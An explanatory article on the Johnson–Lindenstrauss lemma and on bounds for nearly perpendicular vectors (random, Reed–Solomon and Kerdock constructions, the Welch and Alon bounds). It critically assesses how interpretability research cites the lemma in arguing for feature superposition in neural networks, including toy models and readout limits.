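# The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and the case for superposition in neural networks

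## What does the lemma say, and how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space?

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is a 1984 theorem that any set of points in a space of very many dimensions can be mapped into far fewer dimensions with the distances between the points almost unchanged. Computer scientists use it to shrink data before they search or compare it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, cite it for a different reason. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, yet a language model whose internal vectors have a few thousand dimensions seems to represent far more than a few thousand properties of its text. A corollary of the lemma helps explain this, because a space can hold an enormous number of directions if they need only be nearly perpendicular.

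Some vocabulary first. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of d numbers, the activation vector, which one can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. In the smallest GPT-2 model d is 768, and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it is 4,096. A feature is a property of the input, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function of the input alone, so features exist whether or not any network represents them. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the activation vector x is a weighted sum

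x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N,

where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is a fixed vector, here of length 1, called its feature direction. The overlap of two feature directions is their inner product, which for unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at a right angle. Overlap has a price that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call interference: a reading taken along one feature's direction also picks up every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Superposition, an idea that Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* made prominent in 2022, means representing more features than dimensions in overlapping directions from which one can still recover the features.

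A d-dimensional space holds at most d exactly perpendicular directions. If a weighted sum of mutually perpendicular unit vectors equals zero, its inner product with any one of them is also zero. That inner product equals the vector's own weight, because all the other terms vanish, so every weight must be zero. This means that no vector in the set is a weighted sum of the others, and d dimensions hold at most d such vectors. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives this proof and cautions that nearly perpendicular vectors beyond the first d add no dimensions to the space. Any set of more than d vectors contains some that are weighted sums of the rest, however small the overlaps.

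### The lemma and its proof

Take any N points in a space of D dimensions, and choose a distortion ε between 0 and 1/2. Then there is a linear map L into d dimensions, with d of order log N / ε², such that for every pair of points x and y

(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Lx − Ly‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖².

In the formula, d grows with the logarithm of the number of points and does not depend on the original dimension D. The constant depends on the proof. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) collects versions from textbooks and lecture notes with constants from 8 to 200. With a constant of 8 and ε = 0.1, ten thousand images of a million pixels each fit into a little over 7,000 dimensions, and ten million fit into about 13,000.

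William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss used the lemma to extend functions that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. In *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space*, they studied how much this factor must grow when a function known on only N points is extended to a larger space, with values in a Hilbert space (a Euclidean space that may have infinitely many dimensions). If the values are single numbers, the factor need not grow. If they have d coordinates, extending each coordinate separately multiplies the factor by at most √d. With the lemma, one can first map the N values into about log N coordinates, so the extension multiplies the factor by only about √(log N). A classical extension theorem then carries the function back to the original Hilbert space without increasing the factor further.

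Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved the lemma with a random projection, which rotates the space at random, keeps the first d coordinates and rescales them. A common modern version replaces the rotation with a d × D matrix of independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For any fixed unit vector, the squared length of its image is the average of d independent squared standard normals. Its expected value is therefore 1, and the chance that it differs from 1 by more than ε is at most 2exp(−cdε²) for some constant c. The lemma requires the squared length to be within ε of 1 for all N(N − 1)/2 differences between points at once, each scaled to length 1. Adding up the separate chances of failure (the "union bound") gives a total below N² exp(−cdε²), which drops below 1 once d exceeds 2 ln N / (cε²). A random matrix then has some chance of working for all pairs, so a matrix that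 works must exist. This bound on d is logarithmic in N because the number of pairs grows like N², while the chance of failure for each pair falls exponentially in d.

### From distances to directions

To get nearly perpendicular directions out of a statement about distances, apply the lemma to N + 1 particular points: the origin and N perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_N in N dimensions. Each eᵢ lies at squared distance 1 from the origin, so the squared length of its image lies within 1 ± ε. Any two of them lie at squared distance 2 from each other, so their images lie at squared distance within 2 ± 2ε. Now write the inner product in terms of lengths:

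⟨Leᵢ, Leⱼ⟩ = ½(‖Leᵢ‖² + ‖Leⱼ‖² − ‖Leᵢ − Leⱼ‖²).

The two squared lengths together contribute an error of at most 2ε, and the squared distance contributes at most another 2ε. Half of the total is 2ε, so no two images have an inner product larger than 2ε in absolute value. The images are not quite unit vectors, and rescaling them to length 1 divides each inner product by at least 1 − ε, which leaves overlaps of at most 2ε/(1 − ε). So N directions with small overlaps fit into about log N / ε² dimensions. For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

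This route gives poor numerical guarantees. For d = 4,096, overlaps up to μ = 0.2 and the constant 8, the lemma guarantees only 67 directions, although the space already has 4,096 perpendicular ones. Luisto found the same problem in 768 dimensions, where the guarantee was 13 directions for overlaps of roughly a third, after rounding a little in the lemma's favour. The guarantee does grow exponentially with dimension, but for overlaps of 0.1 it exceeds the number of dimensions only when there are tens of thousands of them. The guarantee is weak partly because the lemma must hold for every possible set of points, which is a much stronger requirement than finding nearly perpendicular directions.

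### A direct count

It is better to skip the lemma and draw the directions at random. Suppose each of N vectors has d coordinates, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss. Every vector then has length 1. The inner product of two vectors is the average of d independent random signs, so its mean is 0 and its size is typically about 1/√d. Call the absolute value of this inner product the overlap. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded random variables strays from its mean, bounds the probability that a pair has overlap μ or more by 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so by the union bound the probability that any pair overlaps that much is at most N(N − 1)exp(−dμ²/2), which is below 1 for N up to about exp(dμ²/4).

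For d = 4,096, this gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions at μ = 0.2, about 28,000 at μ = 0.1, and 13 at μ = 0.05.

The formula is very sensitive to both the tolerance μ, which is squared in the exponent, and the dimension d. Solving for μ gives 2√(ln N / d) as the approximate size of the worst overlap among N random directions. For 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.24. For 10 trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, the width of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it is about 0.12. The second set has a hundred million times as many directions, but its worst overlap is half as large because the space has about eleven times as many dimensions. The overlap between a typical direction and its worst neighbour also halves, from roughly 0.17 to 0.085.

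The figure of 13 comes from drawing all the vectors at random and requiring that no pair overlap by more than 0.05. It doesn't limit how many vectors fit in the space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016, and 0.05 is only 3.2 times that. A set of 4,096 random sign vectors has over eight million pairs, and on average more than 11,000 of them overlap by more than 0.05, so random drawing fails at this tolerance.

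Choosing the sign vectors one at a time, and rejecting any candidate that overlaps too much with those already chosen, roughly squares the earlier count. By Hoeffding's inequality, each chosen vector rules out at most a fraction 2exp(−dμ²/2) of all sign vectors, so the set can always grow to at least ½exp(dμ²/2) members. This is close to the best-known result in the older literature, Kainen and Kůrková's lower bound of exp(dμ²/2), which *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), they had already discovered in 1993 that exponentially large sets of nearly perpendicular vectors exist, and introduced the term "quasiorthogonal dimension" for the size of the largest such set. Their work is a better reference for the packing fact than the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

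At small overlaps, though, a deliberate construction can give far more directions than random choice guarantees. One such construction uses Reed–Solomon codes, which are error-correcting codes built from polynomials. In 4,096 dimensions, the coordinates can be arranged as a 64 × 64 grid, with the rows and columns labeled by the elements of the finite field of size 64, a number system with only 64 elements where you can still add, multiply and divide. The graph of a polynomial of degree at most 3 over this field passes through one cell in each column, or 64 cells in all. Putting 1/8 in those coordinates and 0 everywhere else gives a unit vector. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree in at most 3 places, so their vectors overlap by at most 3/64, or about 0.047. There are 64⁴ such polynomials, which gives 16.8 million directions at a tolerance where the random draw guaranteed 13.

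Kerdock codes, another family of error-correcting codes, give sets of directions with still smaller overlaps. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) describes the construction when d is a power of 4. It starts with the coordinate axes and adds d/2 further sets of d perpendicular vectors, whose coordinates are all ±1/√d, with signs taken from the codewords. Any two codewords from different sets differ in (d ± √d)/2 places, so their vectors have an overlap of exactly 1/√d. Within a set the overlap is 0. The total is d(d + 2)/2 directions, which for d = 4,096 comes to 8,392,704, with no overlap above 1/64.

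| Largest overlap μ (d = 4,096) | Random draw | One at a time | Explicit construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10²³ (polynomials of degree up to 12) |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹² (degree up to 6) |
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 1.7 × 10⁷ (degree up to 3) |
| 1/64 ≈ 0.016 | 1 | 1 | 8.4 × 10⁶ (Kerdock) |

The first three rows give only lower bounds, and the true maximum may be far larger. The Kerdock set in the last row is as large as possible, because its size equals the upper limit of d(d + 2)/2 that Abdukhalikov and colleagues cite for directions whose overlaps are all 0 or 1/√d. The same limit holds if any overlap up to 1/√d is allowed. Numerical search also finds far more vectors than the random-draw argument guarantees. Luisto compared random sampling, random projection and a method that starts from random vectors and repeatedly moves each one away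 from its neighbours. The best run with 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions reached a largest overlap of 0.082, a level at which the random-draw argument guarantees only four vectors.

### How many is too many

The oldest of the upper limits is the Welch bound of 1974. For N unit vectors in d dimensions, with N larger than d,

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

Shi and colleagues give a short proof of the Welch bound. The inner products of the N vectors form an N × N table, the Gram matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero because the vectors lie in d dimensions. The squares of d numbers that add up to N must total at least N²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the table, so subtracting N for the diagonal shows that the squared overlaps add up to at least N²/d − N. The largest squared overlap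 is at least the average, and the bound follows. The Kerdock set nearly meets this bound. For its 8,392,704 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.01562 and the largest overlap is 0.015625.

As N grows, the bound levels off at 1/√d, and far fewer directions fit below that value. It follows that if no overlap exceeds 1/√(2d), there are fewer than 2d directions, as Chawin and Haviv (2025) state in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than 8,192 directions fit at a tolerance of 0.011, while more than eight million fit at 0.016.

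For a tolerance μ above 1/√d, the upper bound comes from a theorem Noga Alon proved in 2003 about the rank of matrices close to the identity. In Chawin and Haviv's formulation, the number of directions is at most 2 to the power C·dμ²·log(1/μ), for some constant C and any μ between 1/√d and 1/2. The lower bound from choosing vectors one at a time has dμ² in the exponent without the logarithm, so for a fixed μ both bounds grow exponentially in d, but at different rates. The logarithm is necessary at μ = 1/√d, where the Kerdock sets have about d²/2 directions but exp(dμ²/2) is a constant. The number of directions grows exponentially only if the tolerance stays fixed as d grows. If overlaps can be no more than a few times 1/√d, the number grows as a power of d.

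Welch's inequality has stronger versions for higher powers of the overlaps. For μ = 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions, the best of them caps the count at roughly 4 × 10⁶⁷, far above the 1.7 × 10⁷ that the polynomial construction reaches. For decades, coding theorists have studied the closely related problem of spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere with a limit on their inner products, but exact answers in high dimensions are very rare.

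People easily mistake the limit on improving the lemma for a limit on the number of nearly perpendicular directions. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, proved that for almost the whole range of ε, some sets of N points need on the order of log N / ε² dimensions, whatever map one uses. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, had shown this only for linear maps. Earlier attempts to prove the lemma optimal used nearly perpendicular points as the hard case. They could not have fully succeeded, because when ε is very small, nearly perpendicular sets built from Reed–Solomon codes fit into fewer dimensions than the lemma calls for.

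So Larsen and Nelson used a harder set, consisting of the origin, a collection of perpendicular unit vectors, and many further vectors, each the rescaled sum of 1/(256ε²) of the unit vectors. Each sum has inner product 16ε with the unit vectors in it and 0 with the others. A map that distorts squared distances by at most ε shifts these inner products by at most 4ε, so one can still tell from the images alone which unit vectors went into each sum. One can record the images accurately enough for this in a number of bits proportional to N times the dimension. The dimension therefore can't be much below log N / ε², because there would then be fewer possible records than possible choices of sums.

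The hard sets are thus hard because the map has to preserve a pattern of inner products, some zero and some clearly above zero. A set of directions that need only be nearly perpendicular has no such pattern, and the limit on it comes from Alon's theorem. Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, has since settled the remaining range for the lemma, where ε is close to 1/√N. Up to a constant factor, the dimension needed is the smallest of D, N − 1 and log(2 + ε²N)/ε², and a linear map always achieves it. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the construction of Jain's map, which repeatedly halves the dimension by a random walk through matrices.

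## How does the lemma enter the argument for superposition?

Interpretability researchers came to the packing fact while trying to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. The image classifier InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that this neuron detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a feature they share. Such neurons make it hard to read a network's algorithm off its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

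Olah and colleagues guessed that the network spreads each feature over many neurons to fit in more features than it has neurons, and they called this superposition. The observation behind the guess dates back to at least 2013, when, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a study of vision models found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

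The word "superposition" had also appeared earlier in work on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language system. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the act of tying), weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. For the embedding method GloVe, the cosine between the two averaged 0.91 with ten merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. Recovering the senses from a vector is harder, because infinitely many weighted sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues did it by requiring each word to use only a few of about 2,000 directions shared by all words, so their method already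 depended on sparsity.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If a layer has more feature directions than neurons, the directions can't all line up with neurons, and a neuron responds to every feature whose direction has a component along it. But a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition, because neurons can become polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features on perpendicular directions, each lined up with a neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. They also cite work in which random initialization leaves several features on one neuron even though the network has room for all of them.

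### Five premises

The lemma entered the argument with Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They list two mathematical results which suggest that "something like this might be plausible". One is that a space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions, for which they refer the reader to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The other is compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

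1. Features are directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues point to word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".
2. There are more useful features than dimensions. Language models know, for instance, about a great many individual people, including some of the paper's little-known authors.
3. Nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful, so the features can have directions with small overlaps.
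4. Features are sparse, so interference is rare. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.
5. A nonlinearity can filter out the interference that remains.

The lemma is relevant only to premise 3, which it supports. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are claims about networks and their data, which no geometric theorem could settle. Compressed sensing is relevant to both premises 4 and 5, because its recovery procedures are nonlinear and rely on sparsity.

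Premise 3 is also of little use without premise 4, because it limits only the overlap between any two directions, and interference adds up over all the active features. If fifty features are active and each overlaps with a given direction by 0.1, the false reading along that direction can reach 5, whereas a true reading is at most 1. Even if all five premises hold, they show only that a network would gain from superposition. Experiments are needed to establish whether training produces it.

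### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues ran the experiment on networks small enough to inspect completely. In their notation, x is the list of N feature values (the z's in the weighted sum of the previous section) and h is the activation vector. Each feature value is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The values are independent of each other. A matrix W with d rows and N columns compresses the list into d numbers,

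h = Wx,

so the column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, although its length need not be 1. The network then tries to rebuild the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with each feature's own direction. The bias b adds an adjustable constant to each reading, and the ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error small over the whole data set,

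L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i costs.

This set-up assumes premises 1, 2 and 4. The formula defines the activation vector as a sum of directions, and the experimenters choose N and S. The experiment can still show whether training produces superposition and whether the nonlinearity is necessary for it. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same model without the ReLU, which makes it linear.

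The linear model keeps the d most important features, gives each its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest, however sparse the data. Its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum falls when the model represents another feature. The second grows with every overlap, positive or negative, and this growth always at least offsets the reduction in the first sum from adding an extra feature.

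Adding the ReLU changes the second sum. When only feature i is active, with value 1, the sum becomes Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap now costs nothing, because the ReLU turns the false reading into zero. A small positive overlap costs nothing either if the bias is negative enough to cancel it. With five features of varying importance in two dimensions, training gave these arrangements:

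| Chance that a feature is active | Arrangement | Overlaps (as cosines) | Inputs with two or more active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Two perpendicular features, three dropped | 0 | 100% |
| 20% (80% sparsity) | Two opposed pairs, one feature dropped | 0 and −1 | 26% |
| 10% (90% sparsity) | All five, as a regular pentagon | 0.31 and −0.81 | 8% |

The last column follows from the independence of the features and helps explain why the arrangement changes, because the pentagon works well only when features are active one at a time. The following readings assume unit vectors and no bias. If one feature is active at value 1, the ReLU removes the readings of −0.81, but the two neighbours falsely read 0.31. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, works out that if two neighbouring features are active, each reads 1.31 instead of 1. The other three correctly read zero. If two features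 that are not neighbours are active, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62.

A negative bias can remove interference when only one feature is active, but it makes smaller values read too low. With the five vectors lengthened by about 20% and the bias set to −0.45, a lone feature of value 1 would read as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a lone feature of value 0.5 would read as 0.28. Training reaches a compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

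### Large overlaps

The two superposed arrangements are far from perpendicular. Four directions in a plane are as close to perpendicular as possible when their lines are 45 degrees apart, which gives a largest overlap of 0.71 in absolute value. At 80% sparsity, training instead produced opposed pairs, whose overlap of −1 is the worst possible by that measure. The lemma limits the size of an overlap but not its sign. With a ReLU and features that are never negative, the sign matters a great deal, because an opposed pair gives a wrong reading only when both of its features are active. At 80% sparsity, both features in a given pair are active on 4% of inputs.

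Larger runs gave similar results. With 20 features in 5 dimensions, and importance falling by 30% from each feature to the next, the ReLU model again kept only the top five features when the data was dense. As the data became sparser, the less important features were the first to form opposed pairs, while the most important ones still had their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature the model represented shared dimensions with others, and negative biases appeared. The pattern was essentially the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions. Very small overlaps are impossible at these sizes, because the Welch bound implies that 20 unit vectors in 5 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.40, and 80 in 20 dimensions a pair that overlaps by at least 0.19.

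In further runs, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the model stored two features per dimension, in opposed pairs. At other sparsity levels, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (twisted cubes). Many of these shapes lay in subspaces perpendicular to one another, so a feature overlapped strongly with a few others and not at all with most, whereas a random packing gives every pair a small overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this grouping helps because it keeps many features from interfering at once. They also think there is a good chance that the geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

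The exponential count doesn't appear in these runs either. Doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features the model learned. Elhage and colleagues explain this with a bound from compressed sensing. If each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features also raises the number active at once. N can then grow only in proportion to d, with a factor of about 1/(p log(1/p)), which is large when features are rare but doesn't depend on d.

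Premise 3 still matters in a large network. Opposed pairs store two features per dimension, and square antiprisms store 8/3. To store a hundred per dimension in such small blocks, a network would have to put hundreds of features in each block, and any two active in the same block would be likely to interfere badly. If many features are active at once, small overlaps between all pairs work better, but this arrangement requires a high-dimensional space. The toy models are too small to test this.

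To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ReLU on 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The compression model above can't be used for this because its hidden layer has no activation function to distinguish individual coordinates from other directions. With dense data, each neuron was used for a single feature. As the features became rarer, some neurons were used for several, and when each feature was active on one input in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

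### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows exactly how much the readout matters. Shi and colleagues take two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store them in a single number:

h = z₁ − z₂.

The two feature directions are +1 and −1, so their overlap is −1. Now read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If neither feature is active, or just one, both readings are exact. If both are active, which happens with probability p², then h = 0 and both features read as absent, an error of 1 for each. The mean squared error for each feature is thus p², and its variance is p(1 − p). The share of the variance that the reading explains is

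1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 this is 89%, at p = 0.01 it is 99%, and it approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

The best linear readout of z₁ from h (with a constant allowed) explains a share of the variance in z₁ equal to their squared correlation. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of z₁ with h is v, because z₂ is independent of z₁, and the variance of h is 2v. The squared correlation is therefore v²/(v · 2v) = ½ whatever the value of p, so sparsity doesn't help a linear readout here. The linear readout leaves an error of v/2 on each feature, or v in total, which is the same total error as storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing the average for the second. The ReLU readout has a total error of 2p², which is smaller than v when p is below one third.

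Two features can share a dimension even with an overlap of −1, which is as far from perpendicular as possible. Small overlaps also do not guarantee that the features can be recovered. If there are more features than dimensions and any combination of feature values can occur, some combinations produce the same activation vector, and no readout can tell them apart.

Elhage and colleagues trained their model on the case of two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity and relative importance of the features. The best arrangement switched abruptly between dropping a feature and storing both in opposite directions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without a bias and found another outcome, in which two important and often active features can end up with the same direction, so the model confuses them. Researchers at Redwood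 Research and OpenAI also reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group found that the boundaries between the outcomes are quite different with other activation functions, which is further evidence that much depends on premise 5.

### How later authors cite the lemma

Later papers often put the point more strongly than Elhage and colleagues did. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, write that the lemma "supports the hypothesis" that language models might represent more features than dimensions in this way. If "supports" means that the lemma is evidence about language models, the claim is too strong, because the lemma would be true even if no network had ever used superposition. The lemma does remove the objection that a model has no room for more features than dimensions.

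Garg and colleagues are more careful, calling the lemma and compressed sensing "suggestive" and adding that existing theory had not established clear bounds on how much superposition is possible. They also split premise 1 into two claims, that a network stores features as a sum of directions and that each feature can be read back by a single inner product. The first can hold without the second, as the example with two features in one dimension shows. Shi and colleagues also cite the lemma for the number of directions, but warn that separating directions pair by pair doesn't guarantee that their sums can be recovered.

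Levine writes that "two classical facts explain how this can work": there is room for almost perpendicular directions, which Levine derives from the lemma, and sparse vectors can be recovered. This states the case fairly, because it claims only that superposition is possible and doesn't rest the argument on the lemma alone. However, Levine illustrates superposition with the pentagon, where the first fact plays no part.

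*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) has the strongest wording, describing the superposition hypothesis as "grounded in" the lemma. Guha also argues that when researchers extract millions of features from a model with far fewer dimensions, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. This doesn't follow, because having more directions than dimensions forces some of them to overlap but doesn't limit how much. The opposed pairs in the toy model are a counterexample.

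Guha also finds that the lemma's numerical guarantee is weak for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. From the model's 32,000 word embeddings, Guha estimates that it tolerates overlaps of about 0.065, at which the lemma (with the constant 8) guarantees only about eight directions. The comparison is a little unfair to the lemma, which limits the overlap of every pair, while Guha's tolerance is the average overlap plus two standard deviations, which pairs of related words exceed. Guha then fits a new formula to sets of up to 32,000 vectors that an optimizer had pushed apart, and the formula gives a capacity of about 40 million directions. This extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond the largest set tested, and Guha cautions that the figure is a limit on what the geometry allows, not an estimate of how many features the model has learned.

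## How many features can be read back or computed with at once?

The packing results limit the overlap between two directions at a time, but an activation vector is the sum of the directions of every feature active on the input. A linear readout estimates feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector x with a fixed readout vector bᵢ:

⟨bᵢ, x⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from the other active features. The obvious readout vector for each feature is its own direction (bᵢ = aᵢ). The signal is then exactly zᵢ, and the inner products in the sum are the overlaps.

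Adding directions can destroy information even when they are as spread out as possible. Shi and colleagues place three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to each other, so every overlap is −½. If features are never negative, a ReLU readout recovers all three correctly when only one is active. But the three vectors sum to zero, so when all three features are active with the same value, the activation vector is the same as when none is active, and no readout can distinguish the two cases.

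### Worst cases and typical cases

Suppose a layer represents a million features, of which ten are active at once, each with value 1. Keeping all overlaps below 0.01 guarantees that every reading is within 0.1 of the true value, because ten interfering terms of that size add up to at most 0.1. Random directions with overlaps this small need about 4 ln N / μ² dimensions, which comes to 553,000. A million perpendicular directions would need only about twice as many and would not interfere at all.

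Drawing the directions at random makes their largest overlaps much bigger than they need to be. A Kerdock set in 16,384 dimensions has 134 million directions with overlaps of at most 1/128, so ten active features can add up to a false reading of at most 0.078. No arrangement can do much better by this method, because the Welch bound requires at least 9,900 dimensions for a million directions with overlaps up to 0.01.

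Typical interference is far smaller than these guarantees allow. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 1/64. The overlap can be positive or negative, so ten interfering terms partly cancel, and their sum is typically √(10/4,096), or about 0.05. The largest of a million false readings is about five times the typical size, or 0.25, so a threshold at ½ still separates the active features from the rest. By the same estimate, the threshold starts to fail at around 40 active features.

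A bad combination of features can still cause much more interference. The ten features whose directions overlap most with a given feature's, with the same sign, would together produce a false reading of about 0.7 for that feature. The figure of 0.05 applies when the features active together have unrelated directions, which may not be true in a trained network, so the interference there may be higher or lower. Related features may overlap and also occur in the same texts, which would increase it, while features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little interference, as Shi and colleagues point out.

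The choice of error measure also matters. With ten features active, the squares of a million false readings of typical size 0.05 add up to about 2,400, while the squares of the ten true values add up to 10. Always guessing zero would therefore give a smaller total squared error than this readout. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear readouts can explain on average at most a fraction d/N of that variance, however sparse the features are. This limit is ½ for two features in one dimension, as found in the previous section, and 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. But a threshold at ½ removes almost all of the error, because it sets the false readings to zero.

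### How many dimensions a readout needs

Compressed sensing gives the smallest dimension, but it requires a more elaborate decoder. If at most k of the N features are active, a suitable random choice of directions in d dimensions, with d of order k log(N/k), allows exact recovery. Such a choice keeps the length of every weighted sum of up to 2k directions close to what it would be if the directions were perpendicular. Two different lists of feature values with at most k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so their difference can't map to zero, and they never produce the same activation vector. The decoder finds the right list by picking the one with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the activation vector. For a million features with ten active, k ln(N/k) is about 115, and d is a constant multiple of that.

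Picking that list means solving an optimization problem for each input. A network layer only multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions are needed if each feature must be readable by one fixed inner product. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the readout vectors, but the error must stay below δ for every feature and every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1.

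They prove that d of order k² log N is enough for a fixed δ. The proof uses each feature's direction as its own readout vector and draws the directions at random so that all overlaps are below δ/k. Up to k interfering terms then add up to less than δ. With the constants included, this calculation gave the earlier figure of 553,000. For a fixed k, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with d, as in the packing argument.

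Garg and colleagues also show that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(N/k) for any choice of directions and readout vectors. The inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an N × N matrix of rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each feature must be read correctly when it alone is active. By Alon's theorem, a matrix with diagonal entries near 1 and small entries elsewhere has high rank, so if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be larger than δ/k.

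One such entry isn't enough for a contradiction, because a single feature can interfere by more than δ/k without the total exceeding δ. The proof therefore applies Alon's theorem to every subset of N/(4k + 1) features and finds an interfering pair in each subset. It then treats the features as points in a graph, with a line between each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines in a graph where every subset of a given size contains one. Here it implies that some readout vector picks up more than δ/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so when k features with same-sign contributions are active and no others are, the false reading exceeds δ.

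The two bounds differ by a factor of about log k. Kerdock sets show that the lower bound has the right form in at least one case. They have overlaps of 1/√d, so d = k²/δ² is enough for about d²/2 features, without the factor of log N in the upper bound.

The bias and ReLU that the toy model in the previous section used to remove interference do little to reduce the number of dimensions needed here. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1, and require only that each reading be above some threshold when the feature is active and below it when it is not. They prove that the same lower bound holds for k below √N, and that it extends to any readout that adds a bias and applies an increasing activation function, because such a function can't change the order of the readings. The toy model does better because its training loss is an average, which tolerates rare failures such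 as those of opposed pairs, while the bound applies to readouts that must work for every combination of k features.

### Nearly parallel directions can be readable

Reading features back does not require the small overlaps of premise 3, as Garg and colleagues show. Take N nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, plus two more unit vectors p and q, and set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp, bᵢ = cᵢ + λq.

With λ = 3, any two feature vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the large component along p. The readout vectors are just as close to one another, and each feature vector is nearly perpendicular to its own readout vector, with a cosine of about 0.1. The features are still readable. If p and q occupy two dimensions that the c's don't use, then ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ exactly equals ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, so the readings are the same as if the c's were both the feature directions and the readout vectors.

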